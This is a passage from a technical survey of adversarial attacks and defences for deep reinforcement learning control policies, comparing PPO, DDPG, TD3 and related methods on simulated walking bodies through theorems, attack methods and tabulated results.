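Every deterministic policy does worse than the coin toss from at least one of the three states. But in an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any given stochastic one.

The example also has no optimal policy, if "optimal" means best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from S2 and S3, as "always stay" does, so it must always stay when it observes S2 or S3. It would also have to earn something from S1, so it must sometimes move when it observes S1. The attacker would then present S1 when the policy is really in S2 or S3, reducing the value there below 100. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a different definition of optimality, or policies that remember past observations, might avoid this problem.

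### What the theorems imply for trained networks

The coin toss resists the attack because it ignores its observations, and the deterministic policy "always stay" resists it equally well for the same reason. Randomness only adds a chance of taking the right action in every state when no single action is right in all of them. That chance matters in the example because the attacker can make any state look like any other. In the walking tests, the attacker can only shift each reading slightly, so a deterministic policy whose actions change gradually with its readings may lose little reward.

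The result also depends on comparing policies state by state, whereas robustness tests measure average returns. In the example used to prove the theorem, if an episode is equally likely to start in any of the three states, the deterministic policy "always stay" outperforms the coin toss, with an average return of 66.7 against 50.

Finally, the theorem shows that a defender's best possible policy may have to be stochastic in some problems, but it gives no reason to expect a trained PPO policy to resist attacks better than a trained DDPG or TD3 policy. Ordinary PPO is trained without an attacker, so its training does not favour the kind of randomness that would help, and PPO is deterministic when run with its mean action.

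### From a bound on the loss to a penalty

The defence comes from another theorem in the same paper, which limits how much value the worst attacker can remove:

largest loss ≤ α · D, with α = 2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · R_max

Here R_max is the largest possible size of a single reward, and D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions for a true and a false observation. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

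The bound is a very weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 · R_max, but no two values can differ by more than 200 · R_max, so the bound gives no information unless D is below about 0.01. It is useful as a motivation for penalising changes in the action distribution during training, because a policy whose distribution barely changes within B(s) can lose only a little value.

For PPO, total variation distance is hard to compute, and Zhang and colleagues replace it with the KL divergence, which bounds it from above through D ≤ √(KL/2). PPO's action distribution is a Gaussian whose standard deviations do not depend on the state, and the divergence then reduces to

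KL = ½ · Σⱼ ( shift of mean j / σⱼ )²

with one term for each torque j. The penalty is the largest value of this expression that any false observation in B(s) can cause, summed over the states in the batch. SA-PPO is PPO with this penalty, multiplied by a weight κ.

DDPG needs a different treatment. Two different fixed actions are distributions with no overlap, so their distance is always 1, however close the actions are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine adding Gaussian noise to the deterministic action. For small changes, the distance between the two noisy policies is proportional to the distance between the two actions. SA-DDPG penalises

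max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖₂

which is simply the length of the largest possible change in action. The theoretical bound covers only the version with noise, while the practical effect of the penalty is to make the deterministic policy itself less sensitive.

Both penalties contain an inner search for the most disruptive observation, and ordinary gradient steps cannot begin that search. At ŝ = s the change in action is zero, its smallest possible value, so the gradient there is zero as well. The paper uses two ways round this:

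- Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step, which moves the search away from the starting point. It takes ten steps for PPO and five for DDPG. The result can fall short of the true maximum.
- Convex relaxation bounds the network's output over all of B(s), as in the formal-verification test. The result is at least as large as the true maximum, so pushing it down also pushes the true maximum down.

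The defended policies use the same training settings as the undefended ones, except for κ, which the researchers chose from a short list of values. SA-PPO raises the budget from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training, and SA-DDPG adds the penalty after a million training steps.

### Three heuristic attacks

The critic attack uses a Q critic to find a harmful observation. Starting from the true state s⁰, it takes several steps that lower

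Q(s⁰, π(ŝ))

and keeps ŝ within the budget. This is the PGD procedure from the walker example, and Zhang and colleagues took it from a 2018 paper by Pattanaik and colleagues with one correction. The original also changed the state inside the critic, although the action really takes place in s⁰.

The attack works as intended against DDPG. PPO has no Q critic, so the researchers made the attack lower V(ŝ) instead. This version finds an observation that represents a bad situation, such as a walker about to topple. The policy then takes the action that suits a toppling walker, but that action may do no harm in the true state.

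The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It searches for the observation that changes the policy's output most, using SGLD because the gradient is zero at the original observation. Against PPO it maximises the KL divergence, which divides the shift in each torque by that torque's standard deviation, so the attack concentrates on torques with narrow distributions. Against DDPG it maximises the plain distance between actions, which weights every torque equally. The attack's weakness is that a large change in the action is not always harmful.

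It also maximises the very quantity that the defence penalises. Good results for SA-PPO and SA-DDPG against MAD are therefore close to a check that training worked. The robust Sarsa (RS) attack is a more independent test, and it treats both learners alike:

1. Run the fixed victim policy and record each state s, action a and reward r, with the next state s′ and next action a′.
2. Train a new Q critic so that Q(s, a) approaches r + γ · Q(s′, a′). This update rule is called Sarsa, after the five recorded items.
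3. During training, penalise the critic if a small change to the action a changes its estimate sharply. Such jumps are usually errors and would send the attacker in useless directions.
4. Use the finished critic in the critic attack.

Step 3 often makes a large difference. Against an undefended PPO walker, the new critic cut the return to 2,225 without the penalty and to 914 with it. But the penalty can also weaken the attack. On a simulated humanoid, the return was 716 without the penalty and 1,036 with it.

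A hybrid attack (RS+MAD) combines the two objectives, and a random attack adds noise within the budget as a baseline.

| Attack | Against PPO | Against DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | lowers V(ŝ) | lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)) with the critic from training |
| MAD | maximises KL divergence | maximises distance between actions |
| RS | lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)) with a newly trained critic | the same |

### Results for PPO

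The budgets limit the ℓ∞ norm of changes to the rescaled readings, so ε = 0.05 lets the attacker shift each reading by up to about 5% of its typical variation. Each cell below gives one policy's return without an attack, then its return under the worst of the five attacks, tested on 50 episodes. The hopper is a one-legged jumping body.

| Task | ε | PPO | SA-PPO, SGLD | SA-PPO, convex relaxation |
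|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3168 → 734 | 3523 → 1403 | 3704 → 1224 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 4620 → 914 | 4912 → 2468 | 4487 → 2076 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5271 → 884 | 6624 → 6074 | 6401 → 4690 |

Under attack, undefended PPO keeps between 17% and 23% of its clean return. SA-PPO with SGLD keeps 40% on the hopper, 50% on the walker and 92% on the humanoid, and its clean return is also higher than undefended PPO's. The table gives 884 for the undefended humanoid under attack, but the version of RS without the penalty reduced its return to 716, so the defence's advantage on this task is slightly larger than the table shows.

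A tester's conclusion about the undefended walker depends on the choice of attacks. The walker's return was 4,589 under the critic attack, 4,480 under random noise and 4,469 under MAD, all within 4% of the clean return. A tester who ran only these three would have called ordinary PPO robust, but the RS attack cut the return by 80%.

Because results from a single policy could be luck, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO and SA-PPO at least 15 times on each task and attacked every resulting policy. The median and both quartiles of the returns under the worst attack were higher for SA-PPO. They also varied the attack budget up to 0.1, and SA-PPO's lowest return stayed above PPO's at every budget they tested. On the humanoid task, they first re-tuned ordinary PPO, which raised its return from about 2,000 to about 5,000, so SA-PPO's advantage there was not due to a poorly tuned baseline.

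The paper also tested adversarial training, which runs the critic attack during 50% or 100% of the training steps. This failed badly for PPO. On the walker, the policies never learned to walk, and the clean return fell from 4,620 to −11 with attacks on half the steps and to −113 with attacks on all of them. Because training used the poorly suited attack based on V, these results are stronger evidence against that particular method than against adversarial training in general.

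### Results for DDPG

For DDPG, the researchers trained 11 policies per method and task and reported the one whose return under its worst attack was the median. The ant is a four-legged body, the pendulum task is to balance a pole on a cart, and the reacher is a small arm. Returns on the reacher task are always negative.

| Task | ε | DDPG | SA-DDPG, SGLD | SA-DDPG, convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
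| Ant | 0.2 | 1487 → 142 | 2186 → 2007 | 2254 → 1820 |
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3302 → 606 | 3068 → 1609 | 3128 → 1202 |
| Pendulum | 0.3 | 1000 → 92 | 1000 → 423 | 1000 → 1000 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 → −27.9 | −5.4 → −12.1 | −5.2 → −12.4 |
| Walker | 0.05 | 1870 → 790 | 3318 → 1210 | 4540 → 1986 |

The defence raised the worst-attack return on all five tasks. The quartiles over the 11 runs also rose, which is stronger evidence than the table alone. Adversarial training again did badly. With attacks on half the steps, the hopper's worst-attack return fell from 606 to 41, although its clean return was still 2,694.

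On the walker task, the defended policies also walk much better without an attack. Under attack, undefended DDPG keeps 42% of its clean return, SA-DDPG with SGLD keeps 36%, and SA-DDPG with convex relaxation keeps 44%. At best, the defence more than doubled the return under attack, but it hardly changed the fraction lost, so most of the gain on this task looks like an improvement in ordinary control. On the ant task, SGLD raised the fraction kept from 10% to 92%, which is a real gain in robustness.

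No attack was the most harmful in every test. The undefended pendulum policy kept its perfect score of 1,000 under the random, critic, MAD and hybrid attacks, but fell to 92 under RS. Against SA-DDPG with SGLD, the ordinary critic attack did the most damage on the pendulum, the reacher and the walker. Learned attackers later proved stronger than these heuristic ones.

PPO and DDPG share two tasks at the same nominal budgets:

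| Undefended policy | Hopper retention | Walker retention |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23% | 20% |
| DDPG | 18% | 42% |

PPO retains slightly more of its return on the hopper, and DDPG retains far more on the walker, where it started from a much lower clean return. The results are also hard to compare because the PPO networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, while the DDPG networks have layers of 400 and 300. The critic attack has a different meaning for each learner, and the DDPG figures come from the median of 11 runs, while the PPO table describes a single policy. The returns are not separated by mean and sampled actions, so they cannot show whether sampling protects PPO. These tests support the claim that one type of penalty helps both kinds of policy, but they do not show what effect determinism has.

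### Certificates for the change in action

An attack can fail because the policy is robust or because the attacker searched badly. A certificate removes this doubt about changes in the policy's output, because it is a proven upper limit on how far the output can change under any observation within the budget. Zhang and colleagues computed these limits with convex relaxation and averaged them over 50 episodes. The limits apply to the KL divergence for PPO and to the ℓ2 distance between actions for DDPG.

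| Task | PPO (KL) | SA-PPO (KL) | DDPG (distance) | SA-DDPG (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32.16 | 0.1232 | 2.612 | 0.050 |
| Walker | 31.56 | 0.09831 | 2.484 | 0.169 |
| Humanoid | 925140 | 3.529 | – | – |
| Ant | – | – | 3.972 | 0.181 |
| Pendulum | – | – | 0.992 | 0.787 |
| Reacher | – | – | 1.491 | 0.202 |

The defended policies here are the ones trained with convex relaxation. For the undefended policies, the limits on how much their actions can change were calculated with a tighter method, but they are still so loose that they guarantee almost nothing. The actions may change less than these limits allow, since a loose limit may reflect the method more than the policy.

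Certifying the action also does not certify the return. For SA-PPO on the walker, a divergence of 0.098 corresponds to a total variation distance of at most 0.22, which is about 20 times too large for the bound on lost value to be informative. Certifying the return itself would require following every permitted action through the physics of the body at every step, and nobody knew how to do that for bodies like these.

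The results confirm the gap. For the SA-DDPG walker, the average limit of 0.169 amounts to about 0.07 per torque if the change is spread evenly, or 3.5% of the range from −1 to 1. The attacks still cut its return from 4,540 to 1,986. Small errors in the action are evidently enough to cause this loss when an attacker picks their direction at every step. On the pendulum, the defence tightened the limit only slightly, from 0.992 to 0.787, yet the return under the worst attack rose from 92 to the maximum of 1,000.

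### Why KL and action-distance certificates have no common scale

It is tempting to read across the table and ask whether SA-PPO or SA-DDPG has the better certificate on the walker. The numbers cannot answer this, because the KL divergence depends on how widely PPO spreads its actions. Suppose that a false observation shifts the mean of one torque by 0.1:

| Standard deviation σ | KL = ½ · (0.1/σ)² | Change in the mean action |
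|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 |

The divergence differs by a factor of 100 between the two cases, but the body receives the same error in both if the operator applies the mean action.

A divergence can also be converted into a change in the mean action, given σ. If σ is 0.5 for every torque, a divergence of 0.09831 allows the walker's mean action to move by up to 0.22, which is more than SA-DDPG's 0.169. If σ is 0.05, it allows only 0.022. SA-PPO's certificate could therefore be looser or tighter than SA-DDPG's, depending on σ, which the certificate does not include.

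During training, a PPO policy can lower its KL penalty by responding less to false observations or by widening its action distribution, but only the first makes its mean action more robust. SA-DDPG can't lower its penalty the second way because its policy is deterministic and has no distribution to widen.

### TD3+BC under actor and critic attacks

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues applied these attacks and a similar defence to TD3+BC, the offline version of TD3 that learns from a fixed dataset. Like TD3, it trains a deterministic policy.

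Their actor attack is MAD for a deterministic policy, and their robust critic attack follows the RS method. Both use five steps of PGD with ε = 0.05. The random attack adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε, so about a third of its draws exceed this limit.

The tests covered the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah, a two-legged running body, with three datasets for each. The interquartile mean of the scaled scores over all nine combinations was 87 without an attack. It fell to 71 under random noise, 53 under the actor attack, 37 under the critic attack and 32 under the robust critic attack. TD3 adds noise to its target actions during training, but this did not prevent these losses, probably because the noise smooths the critic's response to actions, while these attacks alter observations.

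Nguyen and colleagues tried two defences. The actor defence penalises the squared change in action between a true and a false observation, much like SA-DDPG. The critic defence penalises the squared change in the critic's estimate, in the hope that a smoother critic will train a smoother actor. Averaged over tasks, datasets and attacks, the score rose from 53 to 57 with the actor defence and to 55 with the critic defence. Those are gains of about 8% and 4%, although the paper's text gives 11% and 10%. The researchers tried five penalty weights and reported the best results, which favours the defended policies.

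Some clear losses don't show up in the averages. Each cell below gives the clean score, then the lowest mean score over the four attacks, from five training seeds. The medium-expert datasets mix expert and mediocre behaviour.

| Dataset and task | TD3+BC | With actor defence | With critic defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert, walker | 79.1 → 43.9 | 88.1 → 54.7 | 95.6 → 60.2 |
| Medium-expert, hopper | 111.8 → 24.9 | 112.2 → 37.8 | 112.1 → 45.3 |
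| Medium-expert, half-cheetah | 91.9 → 23.8 | 66.9 → 22.6 | 80.7 → 22.3 |
| Expert, walker | 104.7 → 67.3 | 106.7 → 76.5 | 95.0 → 48.3 |
| Expert, hopper | 112.3 → 79.3 | 112.1 → 87.0 | 112.2 → 97.8 |
| Expert, half-cheetah | 102.7 → 26.2 | 97.3 → 24.1 | 101.7 → 27.1 |

On the medium-expert half-cheetah, the actor defence lowered the clean score by 25 points, about six times the standard error of the difference, and did not improve the score under the worst attack. Even under random noise, it lowered the score from 60.1 to 44.3. The critic defence harmed the expert walker in every test, lowering its score from 88.6 to 64.0 under the robust critic attack. Yet the same defence gave the best results on the medium-expert walker, so the body alone doesn't determine whether it helps.

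One possible reason is that an offline learner cannot correct the side effects of smoothing. SA-PPO and SA-DDPG keep collecting data from the simulator while they train with the smoothing penalty, so the new data will show whether the smoother policy is performing worse. TD3+BC has only its fixed dataset. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they suggest instead that the critic defence needs data that are both varied and high in return. On their hardware, the defences also increased the time for 500,000 training iterations from 3.05 hours for plain TD3+BC to 4.55 with the actor defence and 5.56 with the critic defence.

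## The 2025 tests of TD3 and PPO under action attacks

The smoothing penalties of 2020 make a policy respond less to false observations, but they do not directly protect against action attacks. In July 2025, Nie and colleagues posted a preprint that adds one defence against action attacks to both TD3 and PPO and tests both learners with the same four attacks. The defence builds on 2019 work that used DDPG. Without the defence, both learners lose most of their return under the strongest attack, and which loses more depends on the task.

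### Two models of a disturbed action

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defined two decision problems in which an adversary interferes with actions. Here, a is the policy's action, ā is the adversary's, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the adversary's strength.

- In the probabilistic action robust Markov decision process (PR-MDP), the body executes a with probability 1 − α and ā with probability α.
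- In the noisy action robust Markov decision process (NR-MDP), the body always executes the blend (1 − α) · a + α · ā.

With α = 0.1, the adversary in the PR-MDP fully controls about one step in ten, as if someone occasionally shoved the robot. In the NR-MDP, it slightly changes every action, as if the robot were heavier than expected.

In the PR-MDP, no stochastic policy does better than the best deterministic one. The expected value of a step is (1 − α) times the value of a, plus α times the value of ā. The policy's choice affects only the first term, so it can always take the action with the highest value.

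In the NR-MDP, the policy's action a and the adversary's action ā are mixed before the reward is computed, so the value of a depends on ā. Tessler and colleagues use a one-state example to prove that the best policy may then have to be stochastic. Actions range from −1 to 1, the two actions are weighted equally (α = 0.5), and the reward for the executed action x is x². If the policy always plays the same action a, the adversary can play −a, which makes both x and the reward 0. If the policy instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the adversary must choose without knowing which, the adversary's best choice is 0 and the reward is 0.25.

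Their experiments nevertheless used DDPG, and they acknowledge that searching only among deterministic policies is suboptimal for the NR-MDP. They trained a deterministic actor and a deterministic adversary together, with a critic that estimated the value of their combined behaviour. They then tested the trained policies without the adversary, on bodies with altered masses and with random actions replacing some of the policy's own. The PR-MDP and NR-MDP versions both beat ordinary DDPG on most tasks, even without a disturbance. The PR-MDP version did worse than DDPG at balancing a pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong for the policy to learn the task. The NR-MDP version was erratic, and slight changes to its settings could radically change the results.

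Later work applied the NR-MDP to other learners. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) adds it to SAC and again tests on altered mass and friction. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) points out a weakness of training against one deterministic adversary. In any state, that adversary always pushes the same way, so the policy can learn to counter that push and remain unprepared for the opposite one.

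### A critic that expects the attack to continue

Nie and colleagues let the attacker's change δ shift every torque by up to ε, whatever the action. How far the NR-MDP adversary can shift a torque depends on the action. With α = 0.1, the adversary can move a torque of 0 by up to 0.1 in either direction, but it can only lower a torque of 1, by up to 0.2.

Training an attacker alongside the policy, as Tessler and colleagues did, needs extra simulation. Nie and colleagues instead train their additional critic, Q_adv, with the update rule

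Q_adv(s, a) ← r + γ · E over s′ of [ min over δ of E over a′ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ]

where E is an average, the policy supplies the next action a′, and no torque changes by more than ε. They call this rule the optimal-adversary-aware Bellman operator.

In an invented example with r = 3 and γ = 0.99, Q_adv for the policy's next action is 300 if the action is executed unchanged and 250 after the worst permitted change. An ordinary update would set the target to 3 + 0.99 · 300 = 300, while this one sets it to 3 + 0.99 · 250 = 250.5. The next state's estimate already includes losses from later attacks, so repeated updates also capture attacks whose harm comes many steps later.

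Each application of the rule shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates by at least the factor γ. The estimates therefore converge to a single answer, the policy's value under the worst attacker whose choice depends only on the state. This guarantee assumes exact calculation. With neural networks and a gradient search for δ, Q_adv is an approximation, and it can be too optimistic if the search misses the worst change.

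### OA-TD3 and OA-PPO

The defended version of TD3 is called OA-TD3. It keeps TD3's two ordinary critics and trains as follows:

1. Run the policy with the usual exploration noise, without an attacker, and store the steps in the replay buffer.
2. Update the two ordinary critics as in TD3.
3. For each stored next state, use 15 to 20 steps of PGD to find the δ that lowers Q_adv most, and form the target for Q_adv from the result.
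4. On every second step, update the actor to raise ω · Q(s, μ(s)) + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, μ(s) + δ*).

Here μ(s) is the deterministic action, δ* is the worst change that PGD finds, and ω is a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 chosen for each task. A higher ω puts more weight on clean return.

The two terms in the last step can push the actor in opposite directions. OA-TD3 deals with this through gradient surgery, a technique from multi-task learning. When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, it removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) for Q and (−2, 1) for Q_adv. Their average is (−0.5, 0.5), which would lower Q. Removing the opposing components gives (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their average, (0.1, 0.7), raises both Q and Q_adv.

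Step 1 saves simulation, but Q_adv probably has to extrapolate for the actions that matter most to the defence. The exploration noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per torque, while a worst-case δ on the walker can shift all six torques by 0.2 at once, so the replay buffer probably holds few actions like that.

OA-PPO keeps PPO's V critic, adds Q_adv, and replaces the advantage A in PPO's objective with

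Ã(s, a) = ω · A(s, a) + (1 − ω) · Q_adv(s, a + δ*)

An action now becomes more likely if it went better than expected or if it would still have a high value after the worst change. The two terms have different scales. An advantage is positive for some actions and negative for others, while Q_adv is a full value, often in the hundreds for a good walker. The formula doesn't rescale them, so anyone reimplementing the method has to guess how much influence ω gives each term.

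In a small maze, TD3 learned to steer a ball along a path close to the walls, where a small disturbance can cause a collision. With the extra critic, OA-TD3 learned a path farther from the walls.

The search for δ* makes training slower. On the walker, the same number of training steps took 5.41 hours with OA-TD3 compared with 1.87 with TD3, and 3.05 hours with OA-PPO compared with 1.60 with PPO. Nie and colleagues note that OA-TD3 and OA-PPO need fewer steps to reach the clean return of their undefended versions, which on this task makes up for part of the extra time with OA-TD3 and all of it with OA-PPO.

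### The five test conditions

Every policy ran under five conditions:

| Condition | Change to the action |
|---|---|
| No attack | none |
| Random | a random amount between −ε and ε for each torque |
| Biggest | −ε or ε at random for each torque |
| Min-Q | the δ that minimises an ordinary Q critic |
| Min-OA-Q | the δ that minimises a Q_adv critic |

Min-Q picks the change that would do most harm if the attack ended immediately afterwards. Min-OA-Q takes into account that it will continue.

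Nie and colleagues trained new attack critics for every victim policy, so they could attack PPO policies with a Q critic, whereas the 2020 critic attack had to use V. To train a critic for Min-OA-Q, they ran the victim while attacking it with the current version of the critic, and updated the critic on the results. The finished attack uses 30 steps of PGD. Min-OA-Q falls between the heuristic attacks and a learned attacker because it has no attacker network but trains its critic by attacking the victim in the simulator. The paper does not give the number of training steps for these critics, so it is hard to judge how close the attack comes to the worst case.

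The listed budgets are ε = 0.15 for the ant (7.5% of each torque's range) and ε = 0.2 for the hopper, the walker and the half-cheetah (10%). The researchers trained at least ten policies per method and report average returns over ten seeds and 100 episodes, with standard errors. The error margins in their TD3 table are unlabelled but are presumably also standard errors.

### Returns without the defence

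The last column gives retention under Min-OA-Q, which was the most harmful attack in every row. The paper has no half-cheetah returns for PPO under attack.

| Task | Learner | No attack | Random | Biggest | Min-Q | Min-OA-Q | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5548 | 5447 | 4656 | 3435 | 719 | 13% |
| Ant | PPO | 2964 | 2429 | 1876 | 540 | −114 | −4% |
| Walker | TD3 | 3953 | 3925 | 3581 | 1938 | 740 | 19% |
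| Walker | PPO | 4324 | 4283 | 3992 | 2511 | 1319 | 31% |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3155 | 2145 | 2134 | 1110 | 621 | 20% |
| Hopper | PPO | 3180 | 2916 | 2713 | 1551 | 1473 | 46% |
| Half-cheetah | TD3 | 9745 | 8985 | 7661 | 5984 | 2941 | 30% |

The direction of the change matters far more than its size. On the walker, the Biggest attack shifted every torque by the full budget and reduced TD3's return by 9%, while Min-OA-Q reduced it by 81% within the same budget. Planning ahead sometimes matters a great deal too. Testing TD3 on the ant with Min-Q alone would have suggested that it retains 62% of its return, but it retained only 13% under Min-OA-Q. For PPO on the hopper, the return was only slightly lower under Min-OA-Q than under Min-Q, at 1,473 compared with 1,551.

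TD3 scores higher than PPO on the ant, and PPO scores higher on the walker and the hopper. Only the hopper result is clear, with PPO leading by 852 and a standard error of about 180. TD3's lead on the ant is 833, with a standard error of about 570, and PPO's lead on the walker is 579, with a standard error of about 510.

TD3's average return on the ant has an error margin of 815 without an attack but only 215 under random changes, although the averages differ by only 2%. If these margins are standard errors over the same ten policies, the random changes cut the spread of the policies' returns to about a quarter. The paper doesn't explain the difference in margins.

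### Returns with the defence

Each of the return columns gives the clean return, then the return under Min-OA-Q.

| Task | Learner | Without defence | With defence | Retention without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TD3 | 5548 → 719 | 6228 → 2853 | 13% → 46% |
| Ant | PPO | 2964 → −114 | 3135 → 523 | −4% → 17% |
| Walker | TD3 | 3953 → 740 | 4725 → 1172 | 19% → 25% |
| Walker | PPO | 4324 → 1319 | 4705 → 1936 | 31% → 41% |
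| Hopper | TD3 | 3155 → 621 | 3618 → 914 | 20% → 25% |
| Hopper | PPO | 3180 → 1473 | 3413 → 2575 | 46% → 75% |
| Half-cheetah | TD3 | 9745 → 2941 | 12088 → 3228 | 30% → 27% |

The defended policy has the higher average in every pair, both without an attack and under the strongest one. The gain under attack is large compared with its standard error in two cases: TD3 on the ant (a gain of 2,134, with a standard error of about 650) and PPO on the hopper (1,102, with a standard error of about 220). On the half-cheetah, the method mainly improved performance without an attack. OA-TD3 earns 2,343 more than TD3 when neither is attacked but only 287 more under Min-OA-Q, so retention falls.

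The defence also had a tuning advantage, because Nie and colleagues chose its training budget and ω separately for each task. The paper does not describe how they kept those choices separate from the final tests.

A much simpler defence explains part of the gain for TD3. The baseline TD3-Noise adds random changes to the actions during training and has no extra critic. These are the returns under Min-OA-Q:

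| Task | TD3 | TD3-Noise | OA-TD3 without gradient surgery | OA-TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 719 | 2130 | 2127 | 2853 |
| Walker | 740 | 1064 | 1068 | 1172 |
| Hopper | 621 | 778 | 812 | 914 |
| Half-cheetah | 2941 | 2902 | 2954 | 3228 |

Without gradient surgery, the extra critic did no better than random noise under the strongest attack. The full method, OA-TD3, had a higher average than TD3-Noise on all four tasks, but never by much more than one standard error of the difference. The evidence for OA-TD3 is stronger under Min-Q, where it beat TD3-Noise by about 1,400 to 1,650 on the ant, the hopper and the half-cheetah, with standard errors between 500 and 560.

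Random noise was less reliable for PPO. It raised the return under Min-OA-Q from 1,473 to 1,773 on the hopper, but lowered it from 1,319 to 899 on the walker. OA-PPO reached 1,852 on the hopper and 1,415 on the walker with an ordinary Q critic, compared with 2,575 and 1,936 with Q_adv. At least on the hopper, the gain seems to depend on the critic's assumption that attacks continue.

Nie and colleagues also trained policies with the two methods from 2019. These policies did badly on the ant and the half-cheetah, with clean returns of 705 and 1,461 respectively. On the half-cheetah they kept 46% of their return under Min-OA-Q, compared with 27% for OA-TD3, but weak policies usually keep a larger share. The comparison is also hard to interpret because each cell gives the higher score of the two methods. A row may therefore combine one method's clean return with the other's attacked return,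 and not describe any single trained policy. Nie and colleagues used the hyperparameters recommended in the 2019 paper, which Tessler and colleagues had tuned on the hopper for altered masses.

### Other budgets on the walker

The paper also varies the test budget for TD3 on the walker. The policies are the same as before, with OA-TD3 trained at ε = 0.2. The ε = 0 column repeats the clean returns.

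| Return under Min-OA-Q | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 3953 | 2492 | 740 | 359 | 95 |
| OA-TD3 | 4725 | 4099 | 1172 | 827 | 351 |

At ε = 0.1, the defended policies keep 87% of their return and the undefended ones keep 63%. The main results use ε = 0.2, where both have collapsed, so the defence looks weaker on this task than it is against a smaller attack budget. The AUC-ε over the whole range is 864 for OA-TD3 and 561 for TD3, or 0.46 and 0.36 when normalised.

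Random changes with a budget of 0.4 left TD3 with a return of 3,465. Well-chosen changes a quarter as large cut it to 2,492.

### Why the results do not rank TD3 against PPO

Nie and colleagues tested whether the defence improves each learner, so they report TD3 and PPO in separate tables with different baselines. They do not claim that a stochastic policy resists action attacks better, though the hopper results could be read that way.

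TD3 trained for one million steps. The main text gives two million for PPO in most environments, but the appendix lists one million as the default. Two million is more likely, at least for the ant, because the paper reports that OA-PPO needed 1.48 million steps there to match PPO's clean return.

The policies also had different returns before any attack, and on the ant, TD3's was nearly twice PPO's. This gap could explain TD3's higher return under attack, but so could any of the other differences between the two algorithms.

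The attack may also have differed in strength between TD3 and PPO. The procedure for training a Min-OA-Q critic assumes a deterministic victim, and the paper does not explain how the researchers adapted it for PPO. It also does not state whether PPO used mean or sampled actions during the tests. If PPO sampled its actions, the result would also depend on whether the attacker chose δ before or after the policy drew each action.

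### The order of moves

A small game shows why the order matters. The policy picks an action a between −0.5 and 0.5, the attacker adds δ, also between −0.5 and 0.5, and the policy's reward is x², where x = a + δ. This is the 2019 example with α = 0.5, where a and δ are the two players' halves of the blend.

Suppose the policy plays 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. If the attacker has to choose δ first, the policy's average payoff is

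½ · (0.5 + δ)² + ½ · (−0.5 + δ)² = 0.25 + δ²

The attacker can do no better than δ = 0, and the policy keeps 0.25. But an attacker who sees the action before choosing δ cancels it, and the policy gets 0.

| Policy | Attacker moves first | Attacker moves second |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance | 0.25 | 0 |

The order makes no difference to a fixed action, because an attacker who knows the policy can predict it.

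Randomness can therefore help against an action attack only if the attacker chooses the change before the policy draws its action. An attacker who moves second can respond to each action with the worst change for that action. A random policy then earns an average of these worst cases, which cannot exceed the best of them, and a deterministic policy could choose the action with the best worst case every time. By contrast, the 2020 theorems show that observation attacks can make randomness necessary.

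Both orders occur in the literature. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lets the attacker see the chosen action, so the attacker moves second. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats defence as a game in which the players take turns. It shows that a defender can efficiently compute the best policy based on the current state if there are no observation attacks. If there are, finding even an approximate solution is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. In practice, the order depends on the threat. Malicious software in a motor controller can read the command before changing it, whereas a heavier leg or a steady wind does not change in response to the action the policy randomly draws.

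Nie and colleagues use both orders in one paper. Their operator takes the minimum over δ outside the average over actions, so its attacker moves first. In the game above, it would give the random policy a value of 0.25. The test attacks, as written, choose δ after the policy has drawn its action a, so the random policy would get 0. OA-PPO's policy update also picks δ* after the draw. The printed pseudo-code for OA-PPO's critic adds δ to the next state and leaves out the action, so it doesn't show which order the program used.

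The same ambiguity affects the proof that the method converges to the best possible policy. One line takes the maximum over actions of the minimum over δ, and a later line reverses the order. For fixed actions in the game, the first expression equals 0 and the second 0.25, so this reversal is not valid in general. The measured returns do not depend on this proof.

For TD3, it doesn't matter whether the attacker moves before or after the policy, because the trained policy always takes the same action in a given state. PPO could not have benefited from hiding its sampled action under either reading of the tests. If the researchers applied the mean action, no action was sampled, and if they did sample, the attack as written had access to the result. PPO's better return on the hopper must therefore have another cause.

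## Learned attackers and the 2025 comparison of PPO with SAC

The attacks described so far choose each change by gradient search or at random. A learned attacker is a second policy, trained in the simulator to lower the return of one fixed victim. Since 2021, learned attackers have repeatedly broken observation defences that had looked strong against heuristic attacks. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test defended versions of PPO and SAC. Both algorithms train stochastic policies, so the comparison can show differences between training methods but not the effect of making a policy deterministic.

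### SA-RL: an attacker trained against one victim

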